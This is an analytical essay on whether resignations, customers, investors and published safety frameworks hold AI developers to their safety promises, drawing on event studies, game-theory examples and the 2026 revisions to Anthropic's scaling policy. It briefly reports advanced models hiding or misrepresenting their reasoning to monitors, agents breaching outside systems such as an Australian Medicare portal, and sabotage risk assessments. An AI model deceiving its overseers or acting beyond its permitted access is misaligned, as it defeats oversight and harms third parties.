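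Anthropic had already lost Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, in February. Resignations like these are hard for outsiders to interpret, because State of AI is probably right that a laboratory recruiting people worried about extinction will sometimes have one resign over that worry. The formula for accidents shows why this matters. Suppose a careless developer has a public resignation over safety in 60% of years, and customers leave for good after any such resignation. If careful developers have one in only 5% of years, fear of resignations would keep a developer from giving in to a temptation of up to 34. If careful developers have one in 20% of years, the limit falls to about 13, which is too low to protect the promise. Resignations may therefore be least informative to customers at the developers that hire the most safety-minded people.

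On November 24 the news site Axios published a broader account, based on more than two dozen sources. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

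Customers could not have known this, because none of them had used the models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so, customers would have nothing to judge, and employees would be almost the only people able to notice neglect. Even employees may not see enough, since the sources told Mills that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given a misleading account of it.

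Both companies answered that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Pressure from staff may have prompted these measures, but the companies could have had other reasons, and Axios did not establish a connection.

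### When staff have got their way

The clearest success for former staff is the change to OpenAI's exit agreements. Within days of Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then began releasing former employees from the ban on criticism. It also created a board safety committee that month, though this may have had little to do with the resignations.

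In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

OpenAI's employees showed their greatest strength in defending their chief executive, Sam Altman, rather than in holding the company to a promise. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and he was back within five days. Employees were also waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. The threat was believable because almost everyone had signed the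 same letter and Microsoft had offered them jobs. A safety researcher who resigns alone cannot be sure that anyone else will follow.

In each of these cases, everyone could check whether the employer had given in. Altman's return as chief executive was public, and former employees could read whether OpenAI had released them. Staff would find it harder to enforce a demand for more thorough testing, because management can agree, announce a new procedure and still leave too little time to carry it out. Only the people doing the tests would know, and they would have to decide again whether to leave.

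## Do customers and investors punish firms for unsafe conduct?

Even when outsiders learn that a developer has neglected safety, the developer loses money only if they act on it. In the base case, customers permanently stop paying the whole premium. If they withheld only part of it, they would have to withhold at least 22% to deter the developer if neglect were always discovered, and at least 44% if the chance of discovery were 50%.

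Economists estimate such losses with event studies. They use the movement of the whole stock market to predict how a company's shares would have moved without the news, and attribute the rest of the change to the news. Because a share price reflects expected profits, it falls if investors think customers will leave. Subtracting any fines and compensation from the fall in the company's market value gives an estimate of the damage to its reputation.

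### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used the unusual way British regulators announced misconduct. In the 2000s, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange kept their investigations secret until they had finished, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholders hardly ever sued afterwards. Investors therefore got all the news at once, whereas in the United States it often comes out over several years.

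Of the 341 announcements between January 2001 and January 2011, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues dropped more than half of these, mostly because the news had leaked early or the size of the compensation was unclear. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, the firm had harmed third parties, as when a bank failed to guard against money laundering by its clients.

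| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation, as a share of the firm's value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Estimated effect of lost reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

On average across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine. By these figures, a firm worth £1 billion that mistreated its customers would lose about £23 million from damage to its reputation and £3 million in fines and compensation. When the victims were third parties, investors did not react detectably, and the small gain in the table could easily be due to chance.

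Only fourteen cases involved third-party harm, and half of them were failures to report transactions, which customers may have regarded as paperwork. But regulators fined the third-party offences more heavily, at 0.19% of the firm's value compared with 0.13% for the others. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded, the average fall in share value after harm to customers or investors halved to 1.3% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests. The reaction to third-party harm stayed close to zero.

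Research on pollution points the same way. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first press report of an allegation cut the company's share value by 1.69% on average. Where the penalties were known, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million, and the cost of cleaning up and complying with the law averaged $93.6 million. Lost reputation accounted for perhaps a fifth of the fall in share value, and could have accounted for none of it.

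Earlier work by the same researchers had put the share due to reputation at over 90% for fraud, whose victims usually do business with the company. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the pollution study, confirmed its result, and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data.

This is probably because a customer who buys paint from a polluter still gets good paint. In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because the market imposes no penalty beyond the fine.

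An AI developer can harm both its customers and third parties. If its model leaks an insurer's files, the insurer is the victim and can leave. If criminals use the model to attack a hospital that has never bought from the developer, the insurer's service is unaffected. But customers may react to some third-party harm out of concern for themselves. A paint maker's pollution reveals little about the quality of its paint, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer might one day do the same to a customer's. Customers have less reason for such concern when a person deliberately misused the model.

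### What passengers do after a crash

If customers punish unsafe firms in any industry, they should do so in air travel, because plane crashes kill the airline's own customers and are widely reported. Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety, counted 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets in the *New York Times* in the year to September 1989, compared with seven about cancer.

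Investors punish airlines only mildly for fatal accidents. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 74 fatal accidents on American airlines between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's share value fell by about 1.5% over two days, an average of $12 million in 1990 dollars. They describe these losses as quite small relative to an accident's total cost to society.

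They also estimated how many passengers stayed away. Before 1978, when the government still regulated fares and routes, passengers hardly reacted. After 13 later crashes, the airline involved lost the equivalent of 10 to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly in the first two months, but this estimate is barely distinguishable from chance. The reaction was stronger in Taiwan. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a study of crashes there between 1981 and 1999, which found that the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months. Its rivals temporarily lost about 5% of theirs, so careful airlines also lost business because of another airline's accident.

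*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) examined whether investors consider who was to blame for a crash, comparing 34 crashes caused by pilot error with 22 for which the airline was not at fault. After pilot error, share values fell by about 2.3% in two days, or $31 million in 1990 dollars. The fall was about half as large when the airline was blameless, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that investors distinguished between the two. Insurers raised premiums after pilot-error crashes, which explained a third to a half of the loss in share value.

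A loss of this size deters very little neglect. Suppose an airline could save money by cutting maintenance, but doing so would raise its chance of a fatal crash by one percentage point each year. If a crash would cost shareholders $31 million, the extra risk would cost them an average of $310,000 a year, so the airline would come out ahead financially if it saved more than that.

These studies don't prove that reputation fails to keep airlines safe. Passengers know that careful airlines occasionally crash, so a single crash should not change their opinion of an airline much. They might desert an airline they knew had skimped on maintenance, and fear of this might keep airlines careful. In that case, researchers would rarely see passengers punish an airline for skimping, because airlines would rarely skimp. But a mild reaction to crashes is equally consistent with passengers forgetting quickly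 or being unable to judge which airlines are safe.

Savage thinks passengers can recognise a notoriously dangerous airline, and some such airlines have had to shrink or close. Passengers find it much harder to rank the rest, much as diners in Los Angeles could not compare kitchens before restaurants displayed grade cards. Carelessness may also take several years to show in an airline's accident rate. A very safe airline cannot easily win customers by advertising its safety, because talk of crashes may put people off flying.

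Aircraft makers deal with passengers only indirectly, through airlines. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Its maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four trading days, and another 10% when the US aviation regulator grounded every DC-10. Yet a study of 18 routes found no systematic change in passengers' willingness to fly on DC-10s over the following six months.

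In the first two weeks after another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided doing so. By the eighth week, bookings were within 10% of their earlier level. McDonnell Douglas shares moved roughly in line with the market throughout. The regulator may therefore have caused much of the damage in 1979, by raising the prospect of expensive modifications and lost orders.

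### When other companies sell the developer's model

An AI developer is often in the position of an aircraft maker. People deal with an insurer's or a travel agency's chatbot and may not know whose model runs it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled who would pay for safety in such a supply chain, with one developer and several competing firms that use its model. They act in this order:

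1. The developer decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the price of access.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

Accidents, such as a chatbot giving a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, cost the firms money through fines or lost reputation. The developer suffers no direct loss in the main version of the model, so it invests in safety only because a safer model commands a higher price. For each unit it sells, a firm's cost is

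a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm adds itself and n is the amount the developer provides. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task. The term b measures how expensive accidents are for the firm, β measures how quickly more data prevents them, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

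Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they have only moved from one agency to another. As long as a firm does some safety training of its own, it stops when

k + n^ρ = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

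where λ is the price of a unit of data and A is how much profit the firm loses when its own costs rise. For the industry's total profit, the right value of A is smaller by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β = 1, each firm's chatbot then gets about 1.5 times as much effective safety training as would be best for the industry's profit. This may still be too little for the public, since Tsoy's measure of industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

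The developer has the opposite problem, because it has already paid for the safety work by the time it bargains over the price, and each firm keeps part of the benefit. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription and do some safety training themselves, the developer gets half of the gain from each deal, and ρ = 0.5. The developer then provides only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The firms would collectively gain by paying it to provide more, but they bargain separately, and none wants to pay for a benefit its rivals will share. The developer can also invest too much if competition makes the firms value safety highly enough, so Tsoy says only that it "may" invest too little.

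Combined with the evidence on pollution, the model suggests that firms will do less safety training when accidents harm outsiders who cannot make them pay. The firms in the model care about accidents only through b, their own cost. If three quarters of the harm fell on such outsiders, b would be a quarter of the full cost. With β = 1, the firms would then aim for half as much safety training as they would if they bore the full cost.

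Tsoy models only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business. The model is therefore somewhat reassuring about chatbots that give bad advice, but not about rare disasters that might bankrupt every firm in the chain.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI agents interfered with outsiders' computer systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and *Information Age* reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during the company's tests and internal work.

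Most of the people affected had not chosen to use the agent that caused the trouble, and no customer could have reacted to the Medicare breach in the months before it became known. Nobody could have measured how these disclosures affected the companies' share prices, because neither company was publicly traded at the time. Sales are a poor substitute measure while demand for AI is growing quickly, because new customers can easily outnumber any who leave over an incident. Anthropic's public listing in November will make event studies of its later incidents possible.

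Punishing developers for incidents can also discourage them from disclosing incidents, and the companies disclosed many of these themselves. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a developer 10 in lost business. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that the news comes out anyway and it loses 25. Keeping quiet costs it only 7.5 on average, so it doesn't disclose. To encourage disclosure, customers would have to raise the penalty for concealment above about 33 or punish developers less when they come forward.

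### A buyer that objected to the limits

The American military punished Anthropic for refusing to take fewer precautions, an exception to our assumption so far that customers prefer a developer that takes more. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

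Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the chronology from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to include an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors also could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose more than its own contract.

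The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

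Anthropic's terms stated the limits, so the Pentagon could read them and object. But the appeals court's majority also accepted a worry about hidden conduct. It wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Careless testing is similarly hard for worried customers to see.

The dispute did not stop Anthropic from attracting investors. In June, three months after the designation, *Anthropic files for IPO* (Freedman) reported that the company was worth nearly $1 trillion and had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up. The Pentagon contract was worth about 0.02% of that. The rise in value does not show that investors rewarded the refusal, because Anthropic's sales of coding tools and other products to businesses also attracted them.

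A developer that depended more on the military might have decided differently. Suppose the Pentagon provides 2 of the yearly premium of 10 in the base case and will leave unless the developer drops its limits. The developer does better to keep the limits if dropping them would lead other customers to withdraw more than 2 a year in protest. If the Pentagon provides 6 of the 10, the developer does better to drop them, even if every other customer then withdraws its premium, since they provide only 4.

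## What have AI developers done with their safety promises?

The Pentagon could object to Anthropic's limits because Anthropic had published them. Developers also publish promises about their own laboratories in safety frameworks, which are the closest thing in AI to the written terms of a relational contract. Customers normally can't sue over a framework, and the developer can rewrite it, although some laws now require large developers to publish one. But anyone can compare each version with the previous one and with what the developer later did. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Those revisions show how a promise can change as it becomes harder to keep.

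### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then promises. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and tied each level to what its models could do. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central passage, in which Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level.

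Anthropic (2026) has since explained what it hoped its policy would achieve. Staff who wanted to launch a model would have to finish the safeguards first. Rivals might copy the policy. When a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act, so that Anthropic would not have to take the most difficult precautions alone.

Some of what Anthropic hoped for has happened. Anthropic built programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and it put its level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Governments moved much more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

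### How the way out widened

A footnote in Anthropic's first policy said the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if even an ordinary competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

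Anthropic also loosened some smaller terms shortly before they would have mattered. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, less than two months before it activated level 3. In May it narrowed the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from the much larger number of people using it.

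Something similar happened with Anthropic's threshold for automating research. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and the requirement, though it had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

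Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes, some of them good. But when a term changes just before it applies, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer has learned something or is avoiding a burden. Gibbons and Henderson's problem of clarity arises here too, because Anthropic had never explained how firm a "commitment" was in a document it expected to revise.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

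Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, was a complete rewrite.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | No such promise |
| Stopping governments from stealing models | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Promised whatever rivals do |
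| Reports | Mainly on particular models | Overall risk every three to six months, including some unreleased models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of goals that are not binding |
| Outside review | Some expert advice | Compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models |

The new policy did not lower any safeguard already in place. In its defense, Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

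Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research institute RAND had described a level of security that could resist the most capable governments, and concluded that nobody could yet achieve it. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intention.

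### A promise that waits for rivals

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with promises that depend on its competitors. It set them out in an appendix that also appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The new promises mostly cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or that double the pace of AI progress.

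- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

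Game theorists would call these promises conditional strategies. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors differs from tit for tat because it does not require Anthropic to cooperate first.

In the base case, suppose two developers each gain 10 a year if both hold back until their safeguards are ready, and nothing if neither does. If only one holds back, it loses 20 and its rival gains 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, continued mutual restraint is worth 100 to each developer, so neither would abandon it for a single gain of 30 followed by nothing. But mutual restraint never starts if each developer waits for the other to hold back first.

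One developer therefore has to go first and risk losing 20. If the rival follows a year later, the first developer gains future profits worth 90; if not, it gives up. Going first is worthwhile if the chance of being followed is at least 20/90, or about 22%. With four rivals, each independently 60% likely to follow, the chance that all four do is only 13%. If developers promise to be careful only while every competitor is, one careless company therefore releases all the others from their promises.

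The promise may not take effect even if competitors are careful, because Anthropic requires strong evidence of their safety work and much of that work is hidden. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in.

The appendix also leaves a gap between its first two cases. If Anthropic is in a close race with companies whose safeguards it cannot judge, the appendix does not require it to delay at all. This could soon matter because Anthropic told American regulators on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based that judgment on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix does not require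 it. In November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

### Broken promise or honest revision?

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. The best evidence is what Anthropic's staff used to say about its policy. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company.

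Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, adds that Anthropic benefited from this impression. He argues that the company and its staff used the promises to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the company's tone and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Thomas said that this showed poor judgement and had played some role in recruitment, but doubted that it had made regulation worse. Thomas also said that staff had been discussing something like the new policy since January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

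The economic objection is that a developer can benefit from such a promise and withdraw it before having to keep it. Suppose the promise attracts people who are worth an extra 10 a year to the developer, and a pause would cost it 200. If it withdraws the promise just before a pause becomes necessary, it keeps the 10 from each earlier year and avoids the 200 cost. People who foresee this will give nothing extra for the promise. They may also give less for similar promises from other developers, including developers that would have kept theirs.

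The same numbers also support the opposite view. A developer with a reputational stake of 90 was never going to give up 200 to keep its promise, so the promise was not self-enforcing, and admitting this early is better than letting people rely on it until it fails. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. Anthropic's old policy also rewarded the company for not recognising danger. If a company could lose 200 by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a strong reason to read an ambiguous test result in its own favour.

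According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, although their first reaction was negative and they still think dropping the promise makes the release of a dangerously risky model more likely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They would have liked more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or funding for the roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve the most capable models.

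Habryka accepts both arguments, holding that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. This seems right. Anthropic was fairly open in February 2026, and its more serious fault was letting people rely on the promise for more than two years while the exception was in the small print. It could have stated the condition about competitors prominently from the start. People would have trusted it less in 2023, but their trust would have matched what it was prepared to do.

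### What the revision cost Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's critics now trust its promises less but still judge the company by what it does. Mowshowitz suggests replacing the word "committed" with "intending", and expects more from a stand a developer takes today than from a promise to take one later. Anthropic took such a stand two days after the new policy took effect, when it refused the Pentagon's terms. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still credited the company with a relatively strong but inadequate safety culture. This reaction is milder than the permanent distrust in the base case.

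*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in November that the company was losing allies who had helped build it. By then Anthropic had become a public company worth about $1 trillion, and other disputes had strained its relations with the safety movement, so the rewrite cannot explain all of the loss of trust.

Customers do not seem to have punished Anthropic. Its value reached nearly $1 trillion within four months of the rewrite. No one can isolate the rewrite's effect on sales, partly because demand was growing fast and partly because the policy took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. But the British evidence on misconduct would lead us to expect a weak reaction. The promise to pause development mainly protected people other than customers, and dropping it gave most businesses that buy a coding tool little reason to leave.

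A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that critics were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. If only companies that make promises lose trust when they act carelessly, a developer can best protect its reputation by promising nothing.

Anthropic has kept several of its new promises so far. It launched research projects on unusually strong security by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October, almost three months early, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, as the new timetable required. However, Anthropic itself chose these goals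 and judged whether it had met them, a weakness that Williams and Freund compare to marking one's own homework.

It has also narrowed one of the new promises. In February it said it would show the full, unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. Under the July version, it only has to show them to 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Staff are the people best able to notice neglect, so even a small restriction like this deserves attention.

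### Rivals' promises have exits too

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic's two largest rivals had already made some of their promises conditional. In February 2025 Google presented certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

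In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

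That last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it may not prevent a large fall in standards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards scoring 40, and OpenAI judged the extra risk from lowering its own to be small, it could go from 90 to 41 and still be more careful than the rival. This could happen more often with more developers. If each of five has a 10% chance each year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

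In most repeated games, players deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating. OpenAI's threat deters a careless developer only by taking away some of that developer's advantage, and if OpenAI carried it out, the public would face two poorly protected models instead of one.

### Late reports from Google

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a safety report on it until April 16. The first report also gave little detail. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on all significant new models, and in Seoul in 2024 it made further promises to be open. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing it of breaking the Seoul commitments.

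Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had described the March version as experimental and had planned to publish the report when it released the model more generally. The two sides disagreed about what counts as a release, so they could not agree on whether Google had broken its promise, even though anyone can check it by comparing two dates. There is far more room for disagreement about whether a developer has kept a promise to test thoroughly.

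### How the companies score

Sixteen companies eventually signed the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

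A score of zero for security doesn't necessarily mean that a company has poor security. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and a scoring method that relies on disclosure gives no credit for work they keep secret. Scores can also be too high, because a company gets credit for describing a test even if it carried the test out badly.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by others, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and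 a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept or specified when they would pause. Anthropic's decision to drop its own commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has called for a pause in AI development, asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies. The December 2025 edition covered eight developers and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI systems more capable than people. The grades combine the experts' opinions with published evidence and company surveys, so the companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their exact marks.

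### What a kept promise can show

All three assessments mostly measure what companies write and disclose. The evaluation group METR came closer to measuring the hidden work, because Anthropic gave it a private version of the August risk report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

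Anthropic's public report put the acceleration of its progress below the threshold of a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97, just below the threshold, and thought that the public version understated it. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Readers cannot settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers to move faster.

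Even when outsiders can confirm that a developer kept a promise, keeping it may have taken little money or effort. Publishing a framework takes a few people some months. Anthropic describes the cost of its level 3 safeguards as reasonable, although Karnofsky has emphasised how much effort they took. If a developer keeps a promise that costs it 2 units, it might stand to lose 3 units or 90 by breaking it, and outsiders can't tell which from the kept promise alone.

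Macchiavello and Morjaria solved this problem for Kenyan roses by looking at the week when each relationship was most tempting to break but survived. By the same method, a developer's stake is worth at least as much as the most expensive promise it has kept. Anthropic put its military business at risk when it refused to drop its limits for the Pentagon. Its managers may have acted as much from conviction as from concern for its reputation. Either way, the Pentagon contract was tiny compared with the company's value. A long pause could have cost Anthropic far more, but the company withdrew its promise to pause before that promise was tested.

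## How patient are AI developers?

The base case assumes that the developer has a discount factor of 0.9. The developer's finances and expectations about the future could make the discount factor much lower, which would weaken the developer's reason to keep its promise.

### What goes into the discount factor

The discount factor reflects both the cost of capital, which is the yearly return that investors expect for putting money into the company, and the chance that the relationship ends anyway, for example because a customer switches to a cheaper model. If r is the cost of capital and h is the yearly chance of an ending,

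d = (1 − h) / (1 + r)

In the base case r is about 11% and h is zero. Adding a 20% yearly chance of an ending gives

d = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

stake = 0.72 × 10 / (1 − 0.72) = 25.7

The stake falls from 90 to about 26, while neglect still saves 20. Outsiders must now have at least a 78% chance (20 / 25.7) of exposing neglect to deter it, up from 22%.

Growth has the opposite effect. If the trust premium grows by 5% a year, each year's premium is worth 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the previous year's in today's money, and

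stake = 0.945 × 10 / (1 − 0.945) = 171.8

| Yearly chance of an ending | Stake, flat premium | Discovery needed | Stake, premium growing 5% | Discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 22% | 172 | 12% |
| 5% | 59 | 34% | 88 | 23% |
| 10% | 43 | 47% | 57 | 35% |
| 20% | 26 | 78% | 31 | 65% |
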